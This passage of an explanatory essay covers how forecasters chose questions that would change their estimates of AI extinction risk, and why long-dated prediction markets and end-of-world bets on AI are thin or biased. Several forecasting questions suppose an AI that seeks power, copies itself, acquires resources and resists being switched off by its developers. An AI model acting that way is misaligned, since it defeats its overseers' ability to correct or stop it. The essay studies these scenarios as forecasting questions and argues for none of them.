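| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
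| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm. The experts also wanted to know whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI, but the superforecasters found that question of little use. This fits the skeptical superforecasters' preference for seeing AI do something dangerous over arguments about why it might.

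The question about aligned AGI also shows how people can interpret the same answer differently. It resolves yes if, by 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and judged aligned by experts. On average, a yes would raise the experts' estimates by half but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters pictured a world without AGI, while a worried expert would more naturally picture one full of unaligned AGI. Separate questions about whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would have distinguished these cases.

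Later questions were also more useful to experts. Those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with only 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. This is one of the few differences in the expert ratings that is probably not due to chance, and it suggests that early feedback would be of little use to experts.

The exact rankings are not very reliable. The 3.55% for the question about shutting people out depends almost entirely on one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For this person the question was worth 25% of the maximum, while the average for the other seven was about 0.5%. The 6.34% question ranked first because of another strong opinion. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no question was significantly better than any other in either group.

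McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average because one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real minority of forecasters. That is reasonable, but two months earlier, when answering quickly, the same person had valued the same question at only 1.8% of the maximum, and an opinion that changes so much is weak evidence of such a minority.

### Cruxes from the adversarial collaboration

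The skeptics and concerned participants who spent eight weeks debating AI risk in 2023 also looked for cruxes. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the XPT's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. These are sensible questions, because experts rarely change their minds for no reason, but they don't specify what the reason would be. The skeptics' median forecast would not change if the alignment researchers became less worried.

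The answers to six questions would not change the forecast of the median person in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030, and another was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Even deadly events can leave a particular forecaster's estimate unchanged. One skeptic in the data published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* put the risk at 3% and saw a 15% chance that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, this person's estimate would still be 3%.

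Some events would change forecasts a great deal, but questions about them scored poorly because the events seemed so unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave this only about a 0.25% chance. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if experts of their choosing agreed that someone had solved the alignment problem in theory, which the group gave a 5% chance. Such questions are poor choices for a forecasting survey, but governments should probably watch for these events anyway, since a rare warning can be worth acting on.

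### Answers that narrow a disagreement

Value of information concerns one person. To see whether an answer would bring two people closer, Rosenberg and colleagues used *value of discrimination*. It starts from how much each person would gain, in expected logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the disagreement is:

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

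The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if yes + P(not c) × D if no]

The two people may also disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should narrow the gap, and a negative result means the answer should widen it.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was about the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals. It asks whether METR or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make copies of themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

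| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. The disagreement shrinks by about 5% on the logarithmic measure.

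A good crux can work by reassuring the more worried forecaster rather than by frightening the skeptic. Blake and Yael would come closer only if the evaluators found nothing, and nearly all of the change would be in Yael's forecast. A yes would push them further apart, because it would worry Yael much more than Blake.

Yael doesn't expect this to happen on average. Her future forecast, weighted by her own probabilities, is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, the same as her current forecast. The expected narrowing comes from the formula giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely than Yael thinks. If Yael is right about the evaluators, the typical gap will not shrink.

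The same effect explains why the question of whether the alignment researchers will become less worried would widen the disagreement most. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if they did, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The skeptic in that pair put the risk at one in a billion and would not move. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried and the skeptic gave them 1%. A compromise between those forecasts makes that outcome less likely than Riley thought, so the expected disagreement grows by about 10%.

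### Why no single question settles the matter

The answer to a near-term question can, in principle, settle a disagreement about extinction risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning in 2030 whether the growth had happened would remove 99% of their expected disagreement.

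For this to work, Alice and Bob must disagree sharply about one near-term event and agree about what it would mean. The real participants disagreed sharply about some near-term events, but learning the answers would do little to bring their forecasts together. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems by 2030, and the skeptics gave 10%, yet the answer would not change the median forecast in either group. Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about explosive growth by 2070, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. But if it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Some took such growth as a sign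 of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

The gap is so large that no event a skeptic considers likely could move them all the way to the concerned group's position. A skeptic at 0.12% can assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever moving to 20%, by the same rule that troubled Carlsmith when he doubled his estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could greatly reduce a wide disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't always true, but people who have debated for weeks would probably have noticed if their whole disagreement depended on one event.

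People within each group also had different cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The evaluators question, in its short or long version, was the best way to narrow the gap for 49 pairs, while 21 different questions were best for the other 72. When each participant could choose their own best question, it was worth 5.3% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 9.5% to the median skeptic.

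Different events can clearly resolve the same question as yes. If the question is whether an AI will resist being switched off, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against a government, while a skeptic may picture a program that meets the written criteria in some harmless way. Both would be giving honest conditional forecasts, but they would be assuming different events.

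### Several answers at once

One answer changes the forecast very little, but several together might change it more. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four events: AI shutting people out, cheap extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths met with a weak response, and a power-seeking AI that its developers try to shut down. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk in this survey was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

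Multiplying the effects of the separate questions would not give these results, because the questions overlap. If evaluators find that AI can copy itself, it is also more likely that AI will write and release other AI, so the second event changes a forecast less once the first is known. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask about combinations, so nobody can add up its cruxes to see how much of the gap they would close together.

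Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. Four questions have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, which is far too many for a person to judge. AI systems could fill in larger trees if they become good enough at conditional forecasts.

People find conditional forecasts hard too. Some superforecasters at first committed the conjunction fallacy, rating an indicator and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone, and the survey prompted them to correct it. Software can catch such contradictions, but it can't show whether someone would really raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the indicator occurred.

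The quick answers used to choose the shortlist were even less reliable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a question's value to a person after one minute and its value to the same person after 20 minutes was only 0.03. McCaslin and colleagues had also included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the first round, about AI making purchases on its own, and the experts rated it second among all the 2030 questions. The first round may well have eliminated better questions than those it kept.

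### What has happened since

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions and the earliest of the top interview questions run until 2030, but events have already changed the likely answers to some of them. One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. Todd reports that AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Yates reports that Levent Alpöge has used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The answer therefore looks like yes, unless the criteria rule out any human help.

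By both groups' own account, this should hardly affect their view of the risk. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. A participant who kept the same forecast after reading about these two results would be doing roughly what they had said they would. They might still have good reason to change it more, since the question didn't distinguish between a solution in 2026 and one in 2029.

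Revenue from deep learning has also grown much faster than the interview question requires. Superforecasters gave a 33% chance that it would double in every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, and the experts gave 17%. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose nearly fivefold in 2025 alone. But the question covers the whole market, as measured by market research firms, and the answer will be no if revenue fails to double in even one of those periods. If it doubles in all of them, the superforecasters expect to raise their estimates of extinction risk to 2.5 times their present level on average, and the experts to 1.2 times.

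McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether people keep such promises by asking the same forecasters again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Their own surveys contain a small hint. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the superforecasters had expected a yes to have an effect that large for only two of the 13 interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether the change came from the news of those months or from thinking through the 16 combinations.

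## Why long-dated prediction markets are thin

A survey records what forecasters believed on the day they answered, and has to be repeated to find out whether they have changed their minds. A prediction market could do better, because its price can move whenever a trader with a new opinion buys or sells. But people have little reason to trade on questions that resolve decades from now, since the money they would put into a contract could earn a return elsewhere.

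### A contract that pays in 24 years

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if some unlikely event has happened by then. In December 2026, a trader thinks the event has a 3% chance. She could also put her money somewhere safe at 4% a year, where each dollar would grow to:

1.04²⁴ ≈ $2.56

A dollar that arrives at the end of 2050 is therefore worth only 1 / 2.56, or about 39 cents, today. Since "yes" gives her a 3% chance of that dollar, the most she should pay for it is:

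0.03 × 39 ≈ 1.2 cents

She could also bet against the event by buying "no", which costs $1 minus the price of "yes" and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. To her, "no" is worth 0.97 × 39, or about 37.8 cents, so it is worth buying only when "yes" costs more than 62.2 cents.

If "yes" sells for anything between 1.2 and 62.2 cents, she has no reason to trade. At 11 cents, she thinks "yes" costs nearly four times what it should. But "no" would then cost 89 cents, and even if she were certain to win, she would earn 12% over 24 years, or about 0.5% a year.

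The general rule comes from Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* If *q* is the trader's probability, *p* the price of "yes" and *b* the amount to which a dollar would grow elsewhere, she stays out of the market when:

1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

Every trade also needs two people. The buyer of "yes" and the buyer of "no" together put in exactly $1, and one of them gets $1 back in 2050. Even if one is certain that the event will happen and the other is certain that it won't, each values their side at 39 cents. That makes 78 cents, less than the dollar they have to put in, so no price could suit them both. For a trade to make sense to both people, their probabilities must differ by more than *b* − 1:

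| Years until payment | The 3% trader buys "yes" below | She buys "no" when "yes" is above | Disagreement two people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 cents | 6.7 cents | 4 percentage points |
| 4 | 2.6 cents | 17 cents | 17 points |
| 10 | 2.0 cents | 34 cents | 48 points |
| 24 | 1.2 cents | 62 cents | No disagreement is enough |

The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave final risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%, respectively. Two people with estimates that far apart could agree on a price only if the contract paid out within about four and a half years.

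Some real contracts, unlike this one, pay as soon as the event happens. That raises the value of "yes" to as much as 3 cents for this trader, although holders of "no" still have to wait until 2050. Traders can also sell early. Someone might pay 2 cents today, hoping alarming news will push the price to 5 cents next year, but that is partly a bet on how other traders will react. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 post by a developer of a rival site, compares long-dated markets to what users of the play-money site Manifold call a "stonk", a market that never pays out and whose price follows its popularity.

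### What interest on positions changes

The obvious remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. The two largest prediction markets both do so. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, started in October 2024, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, followed in September 2025. In early 2026 they paid 3.25% and 4% a year, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

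If the exchange pays the same 4% the trader could get elsewhere, and the price stays where it is, she gives up nothing by waiting. She buys "yes" when it is below 3 cents and "no" when "yes" is above 3 cents, so there is no longer a range of prices at which she doesn't trade.

A slightly lower rate brings much of that range back. At 3.25%, with the price constant and the interest reinvested at 4%, the growth she gives up for each dollar in the contract falls from a factor of 2.56 to:

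2.56 − (3.25 / 4) × (2.56 − 1) ≈ 1.29

She now buys "yes" below 2.3 cents (3 / 1.29) and "no" below 75 cents (97 / 1.29), which means a "yes" price above 25 cents. Two people would still have to disagree by 29 percentage points to trade.

Over a few years, the same interest almost solves the problem. Kalshi has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency app can trade the contract, lists its price as 44 cents. With three years to run and no interest, anyone who puts the probability between 37% and 49% would have no reason to trade. Interest at 3.25% narrows that range to between 43% and 45%.

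Interest on a position is also less secure than interest on savings, because the exchanges pay it on the position's current market value. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each and the price falls to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 she put in.

Many traders compare a contract with the stock market instead of a savings account. For someone who expects 10% a year from shares, a 24-year contract that pays 4% interest still isn't worth trading at prices from about 0.5 to 85 cents. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest each trader's cash in a diversified portfolio matched to their risk tolerance, so that it would earn roughly what it would have earned elsewhere.

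### Why distant prices drift towards 50%

Antweiler argued that the cost of waiting biases prices as well as reducing trading, because the two sides have to commit different amounts of money. If a contract really worth 20 cents sells for 18 cents, a buyer of "yes" expects to gain 2 cents on an outlay of 18, a return of 11%. If it sells for 22 cents, a buyer of "no" expects to gain the same 2 cents on an outlay of 78, a return of less than 3%. When savings pay 4% and the contract has a year to run, traders will correct the underpricing but not the overpricing. Unlikely events therefore tend to stay overpriced, and by the same logic likely ones stay underpriced.

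Page and Clemen looked for this pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early online exchange, with more than 500,000 transactions. For each price, they estimated how often the event went on to happen:

| Price of "yes" | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger with more than 100 days remaining than with fewer, in both political and other markets. Page and Clemen concluded that markets on events a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one.

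The cost of waiting may not fully explain the bias. Page and Clemen tested a strategy on the later half of the markets, buying "yes" when it cost more than 50 cents and selling it when it cost less. The strategy returned 9.55% on average, and the profit disappeared only for a trader who discounted future money at about 25% a year. Someone whose alternative was a 4% savings account should have taken that profit, and such trades would have corrected the prices. Yet the bias persisted, although Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that good traders expected to earn far more than a bank's rate by moving their money quickly from one bet to the next. Five trades in a row at 2% each, for example, return a little over 10%.

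In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 292 million more recent trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found a similar pattern. In the last hour before a Kalshi market closed, prices were on average about right. More than a month before, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a true chance of about 75%. If the same correction applies at the low end, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2% of the time. Political markets were biased at almost every point before closing, but entertainment markets were about right even more than a month ahead. The cost of waiting can't explain this difference, because a dollar in an Oscars contract earns no more than a dollar in an election contract. Le suspects that in politics, large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and hold the price near the middle.

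Neither study covers horizons nearly as long as a forecast for 2050 needs. The longest Intrade market ran for 649 days, and Le puts all horizons beyond a month into one group. Both studies also provide weak evidence on the small probabilities that matter most for AI catastrophe. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents. Page and Clemen included them and found that prices very close to 0 or 100 cents were fairly accurate. Their model can't explain this, because it implies that if savings earn 5%, nobody should trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents when a year or more remains, yet people did. Page and Clemen guess that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price that others would see.

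### A market populated by AI traders

In real markets, traders usually know less about distant events than near ones, among other differences besides the wait. To isolate the effect of waiting, Maresca ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the results of 200 random draws from the event's true probability. That probability was always 5% or 95%, though the traders didn't know this. After ten rounds of trading, they divided their leftover cash between a safe investment at 4% a year and a stock-like one with an expected return of 10%.

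Half of the markets paid out after four days and half after two years, and half of each group paid interest on positions. The markets were otherwise the same, including in how much the traders knew.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
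| Gap between final buying and selling offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the average error, while an extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase and brought most of the money back into the market. It did much less to narrow the gap between buying and selling offers, and its effect on the final gap could have been due to chance.

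Maresca suggests that earlier research overstated the bias because distant events are harder to predict. But ignorance alone wouldn't produce the pattern on Intrade. If traders knew little and priced accordingly, more prices would lie near 50 cents, but events priced at 20 cents would still happen 20% of the time. The simulation also isn't directly comparable to Intrade, because it tested only events with a true probability of 5% or 95%, close to the extremes where Page and Clemen found little bias.

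The AI traders may have paid too little attention to the cost of waiting. At 4% a year over two years, two people need to disagree by about 8 percentage points before both can gain from holding a contract to the end. With 200 draws each, these traders' estimates would rarely have been that far apart, so strictly rational traders would have finished with almost no contracts. The AI traders finished with 17% of their wealth in contracts, and total trading volume was only 11% lower than in the four-day markets.

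The simulation shows that a longer wait can make prices worse and drive money away when nothing else differs, and that interest can reverse most of this. It can't show how large either effect would be among real people. Maresca left out cautious traders because they hardly took part in trial runs, which probably makes the 62% too high as a guide to the public. The simulated traders also had only one market to bet on, whereas a Kalshi customer can put the same money on a basketball game that ends tonight. Two years is also a short wait, over which the safe investment grows by 8%, compared with 156% over 24 years.

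Kalshi and Polymarket have paid interest too briefly for their own data to show how it affects long-dated markets. When Maresca wrote, no market with a horizon of more than 18 months had both opened and resolved since the payments began.

### How much money is in AI contracts

Most of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is in bets that pay out soon. Asterisk (2026) estimated that sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80% of Polymarket's. It found dozens of AI markets, with a total volume of $25 million. By comparison, traders bet $327 million on Romania's annulled presidential election, and Fortune reported $5.7 billion in bets on the 2026 World Cup final, more than 200 times the total for AI.

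Within AI, the shortest questions do best:

| Contract | Figures from | Deadline | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June (Polymarket) | June 2026 | June 2026 | $1.82 million |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public (Polymarket) | November 2026 | December 2027 | $319,365 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | June 2026 | December 2026 | $78,000 |
| Elon Musk visits Mars (Kalshi) | April 2026 | August 2099, or his death | 116,345 contracts |

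The first and third figures come from Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page that displays Polymarket's data, and the last from *kalshi scraper*, a public dataset. Even the AGI contract had only about seven months left. The Mars contract has nothing to do with AI, but it better shows what a real-money market looks like when the deadline is decades away. Its volume overstates the money at stake because the same contract is counted again each time it changes hands. Traders held about 40,000 contracts in April, and since each pays $1, no more than about $40,000 was at stake.

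Volume is also a poor guide to how easily someone can trade today. Traders judge that by the *spread*, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The Mars contract had a 3-cent spread, from 10 to 13 cents. A reader could take the market's probability to be 10% or 13%, and anyone who bought and immediately sold would lose almost a quarter of their money. Spreads can also be wide on near-term questions. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, "yes" on the favorite range cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents, so buying both to guarantee a dollar cost $1.056. Markets can therefore be thin for reasons other than a distant deadline. This one split its traders among seven ranges.

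The AGI contract had a spread of about 1 cent in June, but the recent trades that Struct lists were for only about $2 to $50. One account bought 15 "yes" contracts for $1.88 and sold them for $1.61, a loss of 14%.

A larger order would have moved the price. The orders waiting in that market, on both sides and at every price, totaled $9,139. If they were evenly divided, about $4,600 would have filled every order on one side, so even $1,000 would probably have shifted the price noticeably. This fits what traders say about Kalshi and Polymarket in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a person who finds a wrong price can typically put in only a few thousand dollars before it corrects. Someone who wanted to make AGI look likelier could also do so for a few thousand dollars.

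Asterisk found that markets lasting at least 90 days were more accurate when their volume was higher, but found no clear relationship in shorter ones. Page and Clemen had found that volume had no effect on the bias in Intrade's prices. Both results can be right, because a thin market's errors may be large without being consistently too high or too low. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant struck, one of them gave German cases a 3% chance of passing a threshold, which they then passed.

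Manifold's traders use play money, which can't earn interest in a savings account, but each trader has a limited supply and wants to use it where it will grow fastest. In 2023, the price in one Manifold market implied a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* attributes such prices to the lopsided stakes that Antweiler described. In a market at 2%, such as one on whether UFOs are alien, someone who bets on "no" needs about 50 times as much capital per contract as someone who bets on "yes". Most of the people willing to tie up that much are skilled traders with better uses for it.

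Metaculus, which news reports often mention alongside these sites, is not a market. Its users submit probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each person once the answer is known. Nobody has to tie up money until 2050, so its long-range forecasts avoid the bias caused by the cost of capital. But users may wait decades to be scored on a question they spend time on, and they lose no money if they neglect it. A Metaculus forecast and a Polymarket price of 12% can therefore be wrong for quite different reasons, and some websites hide this by averaging them.

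The post proposes solving this by giving more weight in long-range forecasts to people who have done well on short-range ones. This would avoid tying up capital, but it assumes that skill at short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones.

### What a contract on AGI pays for

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, but neither defines the term. Holders of "yes" would have a good case for payment if OpenAI called its next chatbot AGI as a marketing slogan, but would probably get nothing if OpenAI built a system that could do every job and called it something else.

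The rule also affects how to read the price. Kalshi's price implies a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030, while the LEAP panel's median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two numbers could both be reasonable, because LEAP's definition of AGI requires far more than an announcement. The gap might also reflect different forecasters, or the tendency of distant prices to drift towards 50%, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

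Even the announcement rule can be disputed. Kalshi uses OpenAI as its source for the outcome, and Polymarket mainly does too, but Polymarket also accepts "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket is a site that grades such rules, and its *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives Polymarket's a C because it names several sources without saying which one decides the outcome if they conflict. Suppose an OpenAI executive says in an interview that "we basically have AGI now", newspapers report it as an announcement, and the company's press office denies it. Polymarket's traders could argue about the outcome for weeks, while Kalshi's would have a better idea of the answer.

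Professional traders read these rules closely, and Astral Codex Ten describes some who profit when the written criteria differ from what an ordinary reader would assume the question means. Their trades can push a price towards the correct probability for the contract as written and away from the probability the public wants to know. Shorter-term AI questions also have this problem. Kalshi decides which AI is best by its rank on Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, and Asterisk objects that votes are a poor measure of ability.

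A definition as detailed as LEAP's would be closer to what people care about, but someone would have to judge whether a system had met it. For a contract that pays in 2050, traders would also have to trust that the exchange and its judges will still exist and will still interpret the definition the same way. Doubts about this make a future payout worth less to both sides, as a higher interest rate would.

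### Automated traders

AI systems that forecast about as well as very good humans could in theory make these markets deeper, since they can watch thousands of contracts at once without tiring. They already trade a lot. One company's system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The company's founder told Astral Codex Ten that the system couldn't repeat this because it had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

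Automated traders that spot pricing mistakes make prices more accurate, but they don't necessarily make a market deeper, because they take the mispriced offers and leave. Depth comes from traders who post offers and keep them open, at the risk that someone better informed will accept them. That risk grows if more of the traders accepting offers are fast, accurate machines, and people may respond by posting smaller offers or wider spreads.

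A successful system would also have little reason to trade long-dated contracts. If it can multiply its capital within months, holding a 2050 contract means giving up far more than 4% a year, so it would ignore the contract at almost any price between 0 and 100 cents. This could change as competition removes the quick profits. A company with more capital than it can use on short-term bets might accept a modest return on long ones, particularly if the exchange paid interest on them.

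In Asterisk, the head of a company that sells AI forecasts analyzed the markets that could be useful to people other than gamblers, such as those on wars, policy and technology. By March 2026, the median volume of such a market had fallen to $42,000, from $81,000 around the 2024 US election, and accuracy had not improved since early 2025.

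## Betting on outcomes that no one could collect on

Interest on positions can compensate traders for a long wait, but not if they will be dead when the contract pays out. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the start of 2051 if humanity has died out by then. Someone who puts the chance at 30% still has no reason to pay even 1 cent for the contract, because it pays only if she and her heirs are dead.

The general argument appears in a study of bond prices by Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. In standard financial theory, an asset's price is an average over all possible futures:

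price today = average of (payout × value of an extra dollar in that future)

An extra dollar is worth nothing after extinction, so futures in which humanity is extinct don't affect the price of any asset. A safe bond that pays $1 at the start of 2051 pays the same as the "no" side of the extinction contract in every future that has people in it. The two should therefore cost the same today, whether traders put the risk of extinction at 0.01% or at 30%. "Yes" and "no" together also pay exactly what the bond pays, so if "no" alone costs as much as the bond, the price of "yes" is zero.

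A real market might still show a price of a few cents, because some people trade for fun and others hope to sell next year to someone more frightened. Neither motive has much to do with the probability of extinction.

### When money loses its value

Andrews and Farboodi point out that a dollar would also be worth nothing if AI made everyone so rich that nobody lacked anything. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds futures in which the bettors have changed beyond recognition, for example by merging with other minds. These possibilities distort the price of contracts on when AGI will arrive, since AGI might bring about such futures.

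Let *q* be a trader's probability that AGI arrives before the deadline, and *v* the value to her of a dollar if it does, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of tied-up money, a fair price for "yes" is:

p = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If *v* is 1, the price equals the probability. Otherwise the same price can reflect very different beliefs, as with Kalshi's 44-cent contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030:

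| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives, compared with a dollar if it doesn't | Probability behind a price of 44 cents |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 76% |
| Half | 61% |
| The same | 44% |
| Double | 28% |

The last row describes someone who expects AGI to take her job. She would need the money most then, so she might buy "yes" as insurance and knowingly pay more than the odds justify. Nobody knows which kind of trader has more influence on the price, so we can't say whether 44 cents is too low or too high. The distortion is probably modest for this contract because it pays on an announcement, and a winner might have years of ordinary life left to spend the money. A contract with a stricter definition of AGI would be based on a better question, but it would pay out closer to when money might stop mattering.

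Fox has made a bet of this kind with the economist Robin Hanson about whether the first AGI to dominate humans will be based on copies of human brains. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund has grown to by then, which compensates the winner for waiting. The winner may still have no use for the money, and the two agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer make sense.

Hanson has also suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter, which would be valuable in a catastrophe that made money worthless. Fox objects that this works only if a shelter would help, the holder has time to reach it and the people at the door still honor tickets. The ticket price would give some indication of the risk of nuclear war, but little indication of the risk from an AI that could open the shelter.

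### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is for the doubter to pay now and the pessimist to repay more later if the world still exists. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the full terms, which Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

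Yudkowsky keeps the $100 whatever happens and repays $200 only if the world survives. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as one in 2017, he breaks even when the probability *P* of the world ending satisfies:

100 = (1 − P) × 200

This gives *P* = 50% over 13 years. If the annual risk *h* is constant, then (1 − h)¹³ = 0.5, so *h* is about 5.2%.

For Caplan, the bet is a loan that doubles in 13 years, a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. He would also have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. If the world ends, $100 in a savings account would be just as useless to him, so we can infer almost nothing from his side of the bet about how likely he thinks doom is.

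The economist Scott Sumner asked below the post how this differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His question undermines the 5.2%. Someone who can borrow from a bank at 2% above inflation would owe it $129 in 2030, in 2017 dollars, and should turn down Caplan's terms however certain he is of doom. The bet makes financial sense only for a pessimist who has no cheaper loan and no savings to spend instead. Even then, if ordinary impatience alone leads him to discount the future by 2% a year, he breaks even at a 35% chance of doom, or 3.3% a year.

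The lender also risks default. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs wouldn't pay, Caplan's expected return would fall from 5.5% to about 3.7% a year. One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was connected to his views on AI. That seems plausible in general, because a person who really expects the world to end has little reason to keep $200 ready for 2030. The lender could ask for a house as security, but a pessimist with a house can usually get a mortgage on better terms.

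Yudkowsky warned against reading much into the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so Yudkowsky proposed, partly as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

Few people have made such bets since. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a second one. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn agreed to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That was less than four years away, so Colburn is paying at least 19% a year above inflation and breaks even only if the risk is at least 16% a year. Most people can borrow at lower rates, so this bet is better evidence of a sincere belief than Yudkowsky's, though $250 is also a small amount to pay to make a point in public.

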